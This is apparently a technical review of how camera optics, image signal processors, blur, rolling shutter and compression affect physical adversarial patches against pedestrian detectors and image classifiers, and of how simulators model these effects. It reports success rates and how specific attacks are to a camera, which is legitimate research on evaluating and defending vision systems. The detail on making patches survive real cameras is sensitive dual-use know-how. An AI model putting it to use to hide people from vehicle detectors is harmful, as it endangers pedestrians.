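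| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Camera-Agnostic Patch, no proxy | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| Camera-Agnostic Patch, random settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
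| Camera-Agnostic Patch, full method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

Wei and colleagues describe detection of the person without a patch as relatively stable across cameras. The detector also found the person in all 120 photographs where they held the random-noise print, which supports this description.

AdvPatch hid the person in 7 of 20 Canon photographs and in none of the 20 iPhone photographs. A researcher with only one of these cameras would have called the patch moderately effective or harmless, depending on which one they had. However, with 20 photographs per camera, chance could explain much of the spread within each row. The averages are more reliable because each is based on 120 photographs.

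The camera alone may not explain why T-SEA did so much worse in the physical test. The patch succeeded in 44.5% of cases when Wei and colleagues pasted it into photographs digitally, but in at most 5% when they printed it. Printing, lighting and the scene changed along with the camera. The researchers also found that T-SEA often makes the detector draw several partial boxes on one person instead of none. The physical test counted these as failures, and the researchers attribute the low score to them.

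### Why the proxy helped

Training with random ISP settings did not improve the printed patch, which succeeded in 68.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% without them. Training against the most damaging settings raised the rate to 95.8%. Expectation over transformation normally picks its changes at random, so adding a range of camera settings to it may achieve little.

Random settings improved the patch in digital tests but not in physical ones. In the digital test, the patch made without the proxy lowered the detector's average precision to 52.8%, the one with random settings to 45.5%, and the one made with the full method to 37.7%, so random settings brought almost half of the full method's improvement.

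The improvement from the full method may not come from the camera alone. The proxy's six settings cover gamma, colour correction, brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, and two kinds of filtering. Printers and lamps also change colours and contrast. During training, Wei and colleagues ran only the patch through the proxy, while a real camera also processes the person and the background. The training may therefore have made the patch robust to colour errors in general. The proxy also left out exposure time, aperture and ISO, which the researchers list as a limitation.

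Compression provides a cleaner comparison, because it changes the photographs after the camera has taken them. Wei and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence and found that it did not work. It even made two of the printed patches much more successful:

| Patch | Success without added compression | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy | 70.0% | 90.8% |
| Random settings | 68.3% | 89.2% |
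| Full method | 95.8% | 93.3% |

Among the 120 photographs of the patch made without the proxy, the number of successful attacks rose from 84 to 109. On ordinary images, the same defence lowered the detector's average precision from 85.0% to 84.7%. The contrast is large, although the two measures are different.

The threshold is a likely reason. If many patched people had confidence scores just above 0.25, a slight drop would make the detector miss them. Compression had the opposite effect on the robot-control patch in *DRIFT*.

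### Whether image processors weaken attacks

Wei and colleagues state that an ISP "inherently attenuates attack performance". They cite a 2022 defence by Zhang, Dong and Heide, which *RAWild* (2026) describes as mapping colour images through a learned ISP to protect classification, segmentation and detection. That defence was designed to remove digital perturbations. An ordinary camera's ISP has a different purpose, and its effect on a printed patch may differ.

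The measurements by Wei and colleagues contradict the claim. They applied four ISP settings to test images containing 855 people, with the patches added digitally. The table shows attack success for five of their nine patterns.

| Pattern | No added ISP | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 14.9% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| AdvPatch | 19.7% | 38.3% | 30.4% | 28.2% | 22.9% |
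| AdvT-shirt | 14.6% | 21.9% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.1% |
| T-SEA | 44.5% | 53.0% | 52.7% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Camera-Agnostic Patch | 54.4% | 64.5% | 73.8% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

Nine patterns and four settings make 36 comparisons. Success rose in 35 and fell in one, for AdvT-shirt under ISP 4.

Part of the rise occurred because the extra processing made people somewhat harder to detect in general. Random noise also "succeeded" more often, by 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points. The rise was larger for the eight adversarial patterns than for random noise in 28 of 32 comparisons. Under ISP 1, for example, the success rate rose by 18.6 points for AdvPatch and 7.6 for random noise. The processing therefore seems to have strengthened most of the attacks beyond its general effect on detection.

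The results are similar when measured by average precision, with T-SEA the one clear exception. By this measure, it became weaker under all four settings, as the detector's score rose from 21.2% to between 22.8% and 27.0%.

One weakness of these tests is that they used finished photographs, which a real camera had already processed once. Processing them again can make an image harsher or flatter than any camera would produce. The results show that an image signal processor (ISP) does not always weaken an attack, but they do not show how often a real ISP strengthens one.

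### Attacks that work on one processor or one lens

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* gives stronger evidence that an attack can depend on the camera. Phan, Mannan and Heide used two hardware ISPs from the automotive field, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software ISPs. One software ISP only demosaics the image, and the other also smooths it with an edge-preserving bilateral filter.

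The researchers photographed pictures on a monitor and added a faint pattern to each raw image to make the image classifier ResNet-101 choose a particular wrong answer. They then ran the raw image through an ISP and gave the result to the classifier. The table shows what happened when they made the pattern for one ISP and processed the image with another.

| Pattern made for | Movidius Myriad 2 | ARM Mali C71 | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
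|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

The attack succeeded in more than 93% of cases when the ISP matched the one the attack was designed for, but usually in only 14% to 40% when it didn't. The true gap is larger than the table shows, because any wrong answer counts as a success when the ISP differs, while only the chosen wrong answer counts when it matches.

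Ordinary images did not have this problem. The researchers had adapted the classifier to the ISPs' output and required it to exceed 70% accuracy on ordinary images with each one. The classifier itself scores about 76% on these images. The four ISPs therefore affected the attack much more than they affected ordinary recognition.

The two software ISPs differ by only one smoothing step, but that can be enough to make an attack fail. A pattern made with the smoothing still worked in 94.3% of cases without it, but a pattern made without the smoothing worked in only 40.4% of cases once the researchers added it. A pattern optimised on unprocessed rendered frames is similar to the second case, because it may rely on detail that the real ISP removes.

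Phan and colleagues then designed patterns to work on one ISP but not the others. These still succeeded in 92.2% of cases on the Movidius and 93.8% on the ARM chip, while the classifier was wrong in less than 5% of cases with each of the other ISPs. In one example, the classifier labelled a dog "missile" with 95% confidence after the Movidius processed the image. With the other three ISPs, it correctly labelled the dog a Japanese spaniel from the same raw image, with 89% to 95% confidence.

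Attacks can be just as specific to a lens. The researchers showed the attacked pictures on the monitor and photographed them through one of two lenses, with the same ISP behind both. Patterns made for a commercial Fujinon lens succeeded in 90.7% of cases with that lens and in 4.5% with a simple three-element lens. Patterns made for the simple lens succeeded in 91.5% of cases with that lens and in 5.2% with the Fujinon. The two lenses differ in how they preserve the contrast of coarse and fine detail, and the researchers think the patterns exploited this difference.

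An ISP can also amplify a pattern. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. They kept the pattern on the monitor within that limit, but the ISP amplified it beyond the limit before it reached the classifier. Up to 58.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 26.6% in the original test of the defence.

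### A proxy can look right and still mislead

The inner workings of the hardware ISPs are secret, so Phan and colleagues could not directly calculate how the ISPs would respond to small changes. They trained neural networks to imitate the ISPs. An early network produced images much like the real ISP's, but attacks made with it often failed on the real hardware.

In one example, the attack was supposed to make the classifier label a photograph of a snowbird as "Shetland". The classifier chose "Shetland" with 83% confidence when the image went through the early proxy, but "snowbird" with 48% confidence when it went through the real ISP. After the researchers also trained the proxy on attacked images, the classifier chose "Shetland" in both cases, with 91% confidence for the proxy and 89% for the real ISP.

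The early proxy failed because an attack needs more than the right picture. It also needs the right gradients, which describe how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose the real ISP turns a brightness *x* into *h*(*x*), and the proxy adds a small ripple with height *a* and period *p*:

$$\tilde h(x) = h(x) + a\sin\frac{2\pi x}{p}, \qquad |\tilde h - h| \le a, \qquad |\tilde h' - h'| \le \frac{2\pi a}{p}$$

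If *a* is 1 step out of 255 and *p* is 4 steps, nobody would see the difference in the image, but the proxy's slope can be wrong by up to 1.57. If the true slope is 1, the proxy's slope can be anywhere from −0.57 to 2.57. At some brightness levels, brightening a pixel would therefore make the proxy's output darker.

A researcher who optimises a patch through a simulated camera needs accurate gradients. If the gradients are poor, the attack may fail, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the detector or the camera resists it. A researcher who tests a finished patch needs only accurate images, but they must be accurate for scenes that contain the patch, not just for ordinary scenes.

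### How far these results apply to cars

None of these experiments tested a printed pattern with a car's camera. Wei and colleagues used ordinary cameras and phones that differed in lens, resolution, exposure control and processing, so their comparison cannot show which of these caused a difference. Phones also process images to suit human taste more heavily than a driving camera needs to. People held the patches, and six cameras cannot photograph a person from exactly the same position at the same moment, so small movements may have added to the spread in the results.

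Phan and colleagues used automotive ISPs, but their patterns were faint and each was made for one particular picture. In the ISP test, the pattern never passed through a lens or onto a sensor. A printed patch is much bolder, and attackers normally design it to work in many scenes, so it should depend less on fine differences between cameras. The figures of 92% on one ISP and less than 5% on the others show how selective an attack can be when it is designed to be selective, not how much a typical patch's effect varies between cars.

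Both studies used models that are now old, and a simulated test can be further from reality with the wrong detector than with the wrong camera. After Wei and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on examples of their patches, the printed patches succeeded in at most 10.8% of cases, and the detector's average precision on ordinary images fell by no more than one percentage point.

### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

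Attacks still work digitally against newer detectors, but no later study appears to have repeated the six-camera comparison. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* includes the Camera-Agnostic Patch in a digital comparison on eight detectors. On a scale where ordinary images score 100, the patch lowered the detection score to 14.67 for YOLOv8 and 13.92 for YOLOv9.

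In that comparison, T-SEA was stronger than the Camera-Agnostic Patch on six of the eight detectors. But when Wei and colleagues printed both patches, T-SEA almost never worked and the Camera-Agnostic Patch almost always did. The studies used different detectors and scoring, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a ranking from a digital test without a camera may be a poor guide to which printed patch is more dangerous.

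A patch can also lose most of its effect when the camera stays the same. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* used one stereo camera both to make and to test its patches. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the printed one, so the printed patch kept less than a quarter of the digital effect. The paper points to printed colours and changes between photographs as causes, so the whole loss can't be attributed to the camera.

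The researchers also photographed three printed patches with the stereo camera, an iPhone 16 and a dash camera. With each camera, about 99% of the pixels differed from the digital original, but a pixel count is again weak evidence about detection. In *Breaking the Illusion*, too, the photographed patch's appearance depended strongly on the surroundings and the camera, and its colours were less saturated than the original's.

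*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes a more controlled method. The researchers placed life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory and showed the patches on a screen, with a black screen and random noise as controls. They kept pose, position and lighting fixed while changing the patch. The attacks generally weakened with distance between 2 and 9 metres, but with large, irregular spikes, which the researchers suspect came partly from losses in the camera. The same set-up would suit a comparison of cameras, since cardboard figures do not move between photographs. Anyone using it would need to check the screen for flicker and moiré, which a printed patch in steady light would not produce in the same way.

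Some newer attacks include the camera in the optimisation. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the Camera-Agnostic Patch and ProjAttacker, which uses a projector, as methods that simulate an ISP. *VIPA* (2026) describes another projector attack, whose neural renderer learns from photographs how the projector and camera together change the scene. If such an attack is more successful, that alone does not show how much of the improvement came from modelling the camera.

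Other studies still treat the camera as one part of a larger step. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes printing attacked images and photographing them to find out whether the effect survives both steps combined. This test can confirm that an attack works with the camera used, but not that it would work with another.

### What a test on ordinary images can settle

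If changing part of the camera model affects the detection of ordinary objects, an attack test needs to model that part accurately too. Otherwise the detector may miss the object for reasons unrelated to the adversarial pattern. Evidence from Elmquist and colleagues suggests that this applies to lens distortion and colour processing.

A camera effect that makes little difference to the detection of ordinary objects can still affect an adversarial attack. Demosaicing and noise made little difference to the detection of cones, which justifies leaving them out of a test of cone detection. But results on ordinary images did not indicate that a single smoothing step would more than halve one attack's success rate, or that JPEG compression would raise another's.

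Researchers can still leave out an effect if they show that it barely changes the pattern itself. On a straight road in daylight, for example, motion blur shifts the roadside patch by a small fraction of a pixel at 15 metres, and no plausible printed patch depends on a shift that small. Without such a calculation or measurement, they need to run the attack with and without the effect. They also cannot correct for a missing camera by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated success rate, because camera processing strengthens some attacks and weakens others.

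## Can camera effects be added after rendering?

Most camera effects can be added after rendering, but the finished image alone is usually not enough. A filter on an ordinary 8-bit frame can add accurate compression and approximate blur and noise, but it cannot recover highlights that have clipped to white, so a good camera model needs the original light levels. Accurate motion blur and rolling-shutter skew also need views of the scene at several moments. Neural networks can make a frame look more like a photograph, but they may also change the adversarial pattern.

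### Filters on finished frames

The method that takes the least computing time changes the pixel values of a finished frame. It needs no access to the graphics engine and also works on recorded images. Morales and Habibi applied such filters to real road images from the nuScenes driving dataset to imitate blur, wrong exposure and noise. At its strongest setting, their exposure filter multiplies or divides the pixel values by four.

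Darkening a finished frame cannot imitate a shorter exposure, because the frame does not record how far a highlight was above white. Suppose three parts of a patch reflect different amounts of light, and the frame clips at a linear brightness of 1.0:

| Part of the patch | Light | Finished frame | Finished frame darkened fourfold | Real exposure four times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
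| Pale grey | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Dark ink | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the dark ink has the correct brightness. The white area is a quarter as bright as it should be, and its border with the pale grey has disappeared. A simulated test of this kind could show an attack failing even though a real camera with a shorter exposure would have recorded the whole pattern.

The gamma curve causes a second error. With a gamma of 2.2, dividing the finished pixel values by four corresponds to dividing the light by about 21. A filter should therefore undo the gamma curve, change the brightness and reapply the curve. The exposure filter by Morales and Habibi also averages each pixel with its neighbours to make the result look more realistic. This averaging alone reduces the contrast of stripes to 85% if they repeat every 8 pixels and to 50% if they repeat every 4. A patch could fail under this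 filter because of the averaging rather than the exposure.

Brightening a dark frame after rendering widens the gaps between its 256 levels. Simulating 16 times as much light multiplies the pixel values by about 3.5, so neighbouring values of 10 and 11 become 35 and 39. Two dark inks with the same value in the original frame stay identical, although a real longer exposure might separate them.

Blur is also inaccurate when applied to clipped or gamma-encoded values. For example, if a one-pixel glint on a glossy car is 50 times as bright as white and smears over 10 pixels, each pixel still receives five times the light needed for white, so a real camera records a white streak. In a clipped frame, the glint has already been reduced to white, or 1.0. A filter that spreads this value over the same 10 pixels produces a dark grey streak of about 90 out of 255, even if it handles gamma correctly.

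Morales and Habibi suggest that focus blur can partly stand in for motion blur. It is a poor substitute when the pattern has a clear direction, because motion blur preserves stripes parallel to the movement and focus blur does not.

### What a single frame cannot show

When a pedestrian walks past a wall, a pixel near the pedestrian's edge may record the pedestrian for half of the exposure and the wall for the rest. A single frame does not show the wall behind the pedestrian, so a filter that adds motion blur after rendering has to estimate it.

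This error is small for the roadside patch in the earlier examples. At 15 metres, the patch moves 5.1 pixels during a 20 ms exposure, while a wall 30 metres away, seen just beside the patch, moves 2.6 pixels. The missing background is therefore a strip about 2.6 pixels wide, beside a patch 58 pixels wide. The error matters more for small patches and for objects that cross in front of the pattern.

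If the camera only rotates, near and distant points shift together in the image and the same parts of the scene stay hidden, so a single frame contains almost everything needed to add motion blur. A researcher can render a slightly wider frame in linear brightness, shift copies of it along the camera's path and average them. Adding blur after rendering is therefore reasonable for vibration and for much of the blur at a street corner, as long as other road users move little during the exposure.

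Adding rolling-shutter skew after rendering has the same limits. A filter can shift each row to imitate a turning camera. For a camera that moves forwards, the filter also needs the distance to every point, and it still has to invent any background that would be visible when one row is exposed but hidden when another is.

Compression is the clearest example of a camera effect that can be added after rendering. A real encoder also receives a finished frame, so the simulation can use the same encoder with the same settings.

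### Camera models that start from light levels

A camera model can avoid the clipping problem if the renderer supplies linear brightness values that can exceed white. CARLA's standard 8-bit output is unsuitable because the tone curve has already been applied. Linear values would not help either if the simulator capped them at white before saving them. With 32-bit numbers, a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes up 25 MB, four times as much as with 8-bit numbers.

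*VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes a simple model of this kind. Its images of synthetic city streets come from Blender Cycles, an open-source renderer that outputs linear floating-point images. The sensor model adds Gaussian noise, sets the exposure from the distribution of pixel brightness, and then applies gamma. It also adds blur and chromatic aberration. Grau and Hagn adjusted the settings to make the images resemble those in Cityscapes, rather than measuring a camera.

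Because the model adds noise before gamma, the noise behaves like a real camera's read noise. But its strength does not depend on the amount of light, so the model has no shot noise.

A segmentation model trained on *VALERIE22* did better on three of five real datasets than models trained on three other synthetic datasets. The synthetic datasets also differed in their streets, people and rendering, so the comparison does not show how much the sensor model contributed.

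### *DiffPhysCam*, layer by layer

For their simulator *DiffPhysCam*, Chen and colleagues measured a FLIR Blackfly S machine-vision camera with a 5 mm lens. The simulator processes light in separate layers, and researchers can adjust a setting in most of them until simulated and real images agree.

| Layer | What it does | Agreement with the real camera |
|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion | Bends the rays before they enter the scene | Calibrated with OpenCV, no error given |
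| Vignetting | Darkens the image towards the corners | Explains about 60% of the measured variation |
| Defocus | Spreads each pixel according to its distance | Blur width wrong by 18% on average |
| Light collection | Converts light into charge | Mean error of 0.05 for red, 0.06 for green and 0.11 for blue |
| Noise | Adds dark current, shot noise and read noise | Poor fit, adjusted by eye |
| Camera response | Applies the ISO gain and produces 16-bit values | Real response was linear, as in the model |
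| Motion blur | Spreads the rays over the exposure time | Blur width wrong by 2.4% on average |

The simulator models vignetting with the formula cos⁴ *θ*, where *θ* is the angle from the lens axis. At full strength, a patch 45° off the axis receives a quarter of the light it would receive in the centre. The researchers photographed white paper to measure how strong the effect was in their lens.

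To calibrate exposure, they placed colour charts in a white box and photographed them with 216 combinations of exposure time, aperture and ISO. They then compared 77,760 colour values with the simulation. The errors in the table are presumably on a scale where full brightness is 1. The blue error is about twice the red one, so the simulation may reproduce a pattern that depends on blue less accurately than a mainly red one.

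The defocus layer calculates the width of the blur, *D*, in pixels:

$$D = \frac{G F^2\,|d-U|}{N C d\,(U-F)}$$

Here *F* is the focal length, *N* the f-number, *C* the pixel size, *d* the distance to the object, *U* the focus distance and *G* the adjustable setting. Chen and colleagues photographed a black and white edge at distances from 16 cm to 2 metres, much closer than most roadside patches. A bell-shaped blur fitted better than a flat one, which had an average error of 25%, but the bell-shaped blur was still 58% too wide in two cases.

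The formula can also model a fixed-focus car camera whose sensor has shifted. With the 2.9 mm lens from the earlier examples and *G* = 1, a focus distance of 0.84 metres has the same effect as a sensor 10 micrometres too far behind the lens. Either one blurs an object 15 metres away over 1.6 pixels. No focus setting can reproduce the opposite error, in which the sensor is too close to the lens and no distance is in focus.

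Noise is the weakest part of the calibration. Measurements at different camera settings should have followed a single line but did not. The researchers therefore used only one setting, ISO 100 with a 256 ms exposure, and then adjusted the noise by comparing images by eye. A night-time attack test would need a new noise calibration for its camera, at the short exposures and high gain that the camera uses.

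The errors for defocus and motion blur come from the same measurements that the researchers used to adjust the simulator, so these errors show how well the formulas can fit this camera, but not how well the formulas would predict a new setting.

### What *DiffPhysCam* leaves out

*DiffPhysCam* omits rolling shutter, chromatic aberration, diffraction, flare and most lens errors other than radial distortion. It outputs full red, green and blue values for every pixel without further processing, so it also omits the colour-filter mosaic, demosaicing, denoising and tone mapping.

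To imitate a car camera, researchers would have to keep only one colour value per pixel, following the sensor's mosaic, and then run the result through an image signal processor (ISP). If the real ISP is secret, they need a model trained to imitate it, which can produce convincing images and still give misleading gradients.

Calibrating the camera also does not correct errors in the virtual scene. Chen and colleagues tested this indirectly when they rebuilt two real scenes from photographs, with and without their camera model. They compared the results with new photographs using PSNR, which measures pixel agreement in decibels (higher is better).

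| Camera model | First real scene | Second real scene |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8.36 dB | 9.49 dB |
| Without defocus | 8.53 dB | 9.55 dB |
| None | 8.24 dB | 9.35 dB |

The full model improved the agreement only slightly, and the model without defocus improved it slightly more. The tests left out lens distortion and nearly all noise. Other errors, probably in the shapes, materials and lighting, were much larger than the effect of the camera model. When the researchers moved a rebuilt scene from one renderer to another, its colours changed visibly although the materials stayed the same. An adversarial pattern could change colour in the same way before its light reaches the simulated camera.

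The computing time depends on how much of the camera the model includes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which ISET, a detailed camera-simulation toolbox, needed more than an hour per image. They consider this too slow for robot simulation.

### Motion blur from several moments

Epic Games offers film-makers a method that averages several images from one exposure. This gives true motion blur without relying on a guess about the background. The renderer has to average linear brightness values and use the same exposure settings for all the images.

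Averaging too few images leaves a row of faint copies instead of a smooth smear. For *n* evenly spaced images, a smear of length *b* and stripes with period *p*, this share of the contrast remains:

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi b/p)}{n\,\sin\left(\pi b/(np)\right)}\right|$$

The table applies this to the roadside patch with 12.5 cm stripes, a car at 20 m/s and an exposure time of 20 ms.

| Images averaged | Contrast left at 15 m | Contrast left at 7.5 m |
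|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 43% |
| 4 | 47% | 23% |
| 8 | 45% | 20% |
| Continuous exposure | 45% | 19% |

Eight images are enough in this example, but they take about eight times as long to render as one. Longer smears need more images. With too few, the simulation preserves too much of the pattern and may overstate the attack's success. Researchers can keep the extra images from disturbing the vehicle physics by recording the drive first and rendering the blur from the recording.

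A ray tracer can simulate motion blur without rendering extra full images by giving each ray its own time within the exposure. *DiffPhysCam* does this with several rays per pixel at random times, so too few rays produce grain instead of faint copies.

To check the result, Chen and colleagues photographed a spinning black and white disc at three speeds and six exposure times. The simulation matched the real blur only after they lengthened its exposure by 28%, so the nominal exposure time would have produced too little blur. Their exposures lasted 30 to 130 ms, all longer than the 20 ms used here for night driving, so the 28% correction needs a new check before use in a car test.

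### Rows from different moments

Rolling shutter needs a separate time for each row, and a separate camera position if the camera moves. Kirch, Pagés and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCam4D*, give row *r* of an image with *H* rows this time:

$$\tau_r = \tau + \left(\frac{r+\frac{1}{2}}{H}-\frac{1}{2}\right)\tau_{\text{ro}}$$

Here *τ* is the time of the middle row and *τ*ro is the time needed to read the whole image. Their method rebuilds moving scenes from video and is not a driving simulator, but the same timing works in any renderer that can assign a time to each row. The researchers compared its output with separate renders for every row, and the two agreed almost exactly.

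An ordinary game engine usually cannot draw one row at a time, but it can draw several complete images and take a horizontal band from each. With a readout time of 30 ms, the roadside patch at 15 metres would move 7.7 pixels between the first and last row. With sixteen bands, the jump between neighbouring bands would be about half a pixel. At the street corner, where the image moves at 503 pixels per second, it would be almost a full pixel. These jumps can cut an adversarial pattern into visible steps, so placing the band borders outside the patch or using more bands helps.

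Row-by-row timing can also reproduce the stripes from a flickering lamp if the virtual lamp flickers at the right rate. Each row must then combine several moments from its exposure, because the exposure averages out part of the flicker.

Extra rays can also produce depth of field and chromatic aberration. Kirch and colleagues imitate a wide lens opening by combining views from different points on it. For colour fringes, they trace rays of several wavelengths, each with a slightly different lens magnification. Their scene stores only red, green and blue, so these three colours stand in for the full spectrum.

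Calculating effects during rendering improves only the simulation of the light that reaches the sensor. Noise, demosaicing and tone mapping still require a camera model.

### Networks that redraw the frame

Image translation uses a neural network to make a rendered frame look like a photograph. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) adapted EPE, the network that came closest to reality in the tests by Elmquist and colleagues, for use with CARLA. The network takes the rendered frame, a map of object classes and several buffers from the engine that describe distance, surface direction and material.

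The researchers trained it for up to three days on 20,014 CARLA frames and real images from datasets such as Cityscapes. The trained tool processes 13 frames per second on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which is fast enough for slow interactive tests, but only if they use one camera.

A model trained on real photographs outlines objects in CARLA images more accurately after translation. Pasios and Nikolaidis scored such a model from 0 to 100 on how well its outlines of roads, cars and other objects overlapped the correct ones. The model scored 51.5 on real Cityscapes images.

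| CARLA town | Original frames | Translated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Town10HD | 28.2 | 34.6 |
| Town01 | 34.7 | 44.0 |

These gains reflect more than camera realism, because the network also changes the lighting, makes cars glossier, adds leaves to trees and paints new clouds. Pasios and Nikolaidis say that much of the translation imitates the real dataset's camera, including the pixelated edges in images from KITTI, another driving dataset. But users cannot set an exposure time or turn off a single camera effect, so they cannot tell which change affected an attack.

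The network also lacks motion data. The researchers left out the engine's motion buffer because it did not improve the pictures, so the network cannot determine how long the smear on a particular patch should be.

### Whether translation keeps the pattern

A translation network may preserve the broad shapes of an adversarial pattern but change the details that make it work. During training, EPE penalises changes to the image's structure, which should protect large blocks of colour. It also rewards surfaces for looking like the same type of object in real photographs. Real cars rarely carry adversarial camouflage, so this reward may push the pattern towards ordinary paint.

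The material buffers offer limited protection. They can include the surface's base colour, which would contain the pattern. But CARLA's metallic buffer mostly gives one level of gloss for each vehicle model, so the network may add bright reflections to a camouflage that should be matt.

This kind of translation has removed rare objects before. Pasios and Nikolaidis report that, in earlier results, EPE removed palm trees from video game images because they are uncommon in the German streets of Cityscapes. Their own version kept the palm trees, so training can reduce the problem, but an adversarial pattern is even less common in the training photographs than a palm tree.

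The feature and segmentation experiments by Pasios and Nikolaidis used ordinary street scenes, so they do not establish what happens to adversarial patterns. Researchers can check their own pattern by translating two renders of the same view, one with normal paint and one with camouflage. They should then compare the pattern's colours and its contrast at the main stripe widths before and after translation.

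Researchers can also have the network translate a scene containing a plain car, then paste in the pattern with the right perspective and shading. If the attack works in this version but fails when the network translates the pattern too, the network has probably damaged the pattern. The pasted version isn't a realistic camera test, because the pattern hasn't had the processing applied to the rest of the frame.

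### Scenes rebuilt from driving footage

Researchers can build the simulation from photographs of a real drive instead of making a virtual city look real. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs, called Gaussians, and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until the rendered views match the photographs. It can then render the scene from new camera positions, though less reliably in places the original cameras did not see.

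Early versions of Gaussian splatting usually assumed a pinhole camera, so users had to straighten wide-angle images first. For a lens with a 170° view, Kirch and colleagues calculate that keeping 150° in a straightened image of the same size makes the centre 3.4 times coarser in each direction. *3DGUT* (2024) avoids the straightening by projecting the blobs directly through a distorted lens. It can also render a distorted view of a scene reconstructed from pinhole images.

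These methods also handle rolling shutter. *SplatAD* (2024), made for driving data, estimates how fast each blob moves across the image and shifts it according to when the sensor reads each pixel. *Gaussian Splatting on the Move* (2024) uses a similar approximation for rolling shutter and motion blur.

In a rolling-shutter image, the row where a moving point appears depends on when the camera sees it, but that time also depends on the row. XSIM, the simulator presented in *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Patakin, Shirokov and colleagues, 2026), guesses the time and corrects it until time and row agree.

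When Patakin and colleagues removed camera rolling shutter from their simulator, its PSNR against unseen frames from six drives fell from 30.03 to 28.95 dB. Keeping rolling shutter reduced the squared pixel error by about 22%. This is consistent with the small effect calculated for a roadside patch, because even a slight shift along every edge in the image lowers PSNR, while a detector may still recognise the same object or respond to the same patch.

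XSIM assumes that the camera and all objects keep a constant speed and rate of turn while the sensor reads the image. This suits smooth driving but not fast vibration. In an example by Kirch and colleagues, a camera shaking 90 times a second completes three cycles during one 33 ms readout, which makes straight lines look wavy, whereas a model with constant motion would only make them lean.

### Adding an adversarial pattern to a rebuilt scene

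Most reconstructions are built from finished photographs, so they include the original camera's clipping, noise reduction and colour processing. Chen and colleagues criticise common methods for treating photographs as direct measurements of light. Applying a camera model to such a scene would process the background a second time, and it could not recover highlights that the original camera had clipped to white.

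An adversarial pattern added later has not passed through the original camera, so it may be sharper, cleaner and more colourful than the scene around it. XSIM also produces the final colours with a small neural network trained on data from the original drive. The network may alter a strongly coloured pattern that was not in that data.

A cleaner test would be to photograph the real pattern during the drive and include it in the reconstruction. But this requires a physical print and makes the result specific to that print, camera and route. The reconstruction also needs enough small blobs to preserve the pattern's fine detail.

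New viewpoints add further uncertainty. Patakin and colleagues measured XSIM's accuracy only on held-out frames from the original route. They also showed example images from 3 metres to the side, but did not measure their accuracy because the recordings contain no real photographs from there. A patch test from another lane would therefore depend on views whose accuracy had not been measured.

### Which effects each method can supply

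The ratings in the table are for each method used on its own, with good calibration. "Faithful" means the method has the information needed to calculate the effect. "Approximate" means it relies on a guess or simplification, and "impossible" means it lacks essential information or does not include that stage of the camera.

| Effect | Filter on a finished 8-bit frame | Camera model on one linear render | Calculation during rendering | Image translation | Reconstruction from photographs |
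|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion | Approximate | Approximate | Faithful | Impossible | Faithful |
| Chromatic aberration | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate | Approximate |
| Defocus | Approximate | Approximate | Faithful | Approximate | Approximate |
| Motion blur from rotation | Approximate | Faithful | Faithful | Impossible | Approximate |
| Other motion blur | Approximate | Approximate | Faithful | Impossible | Approximate |
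| Rolling-shutter skew | Approximate | Approximate | Faithful | Impossible | Approximate |
| Recovery of clipped highlights | Impossible | Faithful | Faithful, with linear output | Impossible | Impossible |
| Noise | Approximate | Faithful | Impossible | Approximate | Approximate |
| Demosaicing and tone mapping | Approximate | Faithful, if the ISP is known | Impossible | Approximate | Approximate |
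| Compression | Faithful | Faithful, with the real encoder | Impossible | Approximate | Approximate |

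## What test would show that a simulated camera predicts real attack results?

In a convincing test, researchers would photograph a printed adversarial pattern with a real car camera and produce the same views with the simulated camera. The simulated camera would pass if the two attack success rates agreed to within a margin chosen beforehand. Physical tests of patches and camouflage rarely allow this comparison because they usually change the scene, the object and the camera at once, and many are too small to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

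### Appearance, measurements and attack results

A simulated camera can match a real one in appearance, measured properties or attack results. To check appearance, researchers test whether people or a neural network can tell real and simulated images apart. To check measured properties, engineers photograph test charts and compare sharpness, noise, lens distortion and response to exposure. To check attack results, researchers run the same detector on both sets of images and compare how often the attack succeeds.

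A simulated camera can produce realistic images and still predict attack results incorrectly. The early ISP proxy in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, for example, produced convincing images, but attacks made with it often failed on the real hardware.

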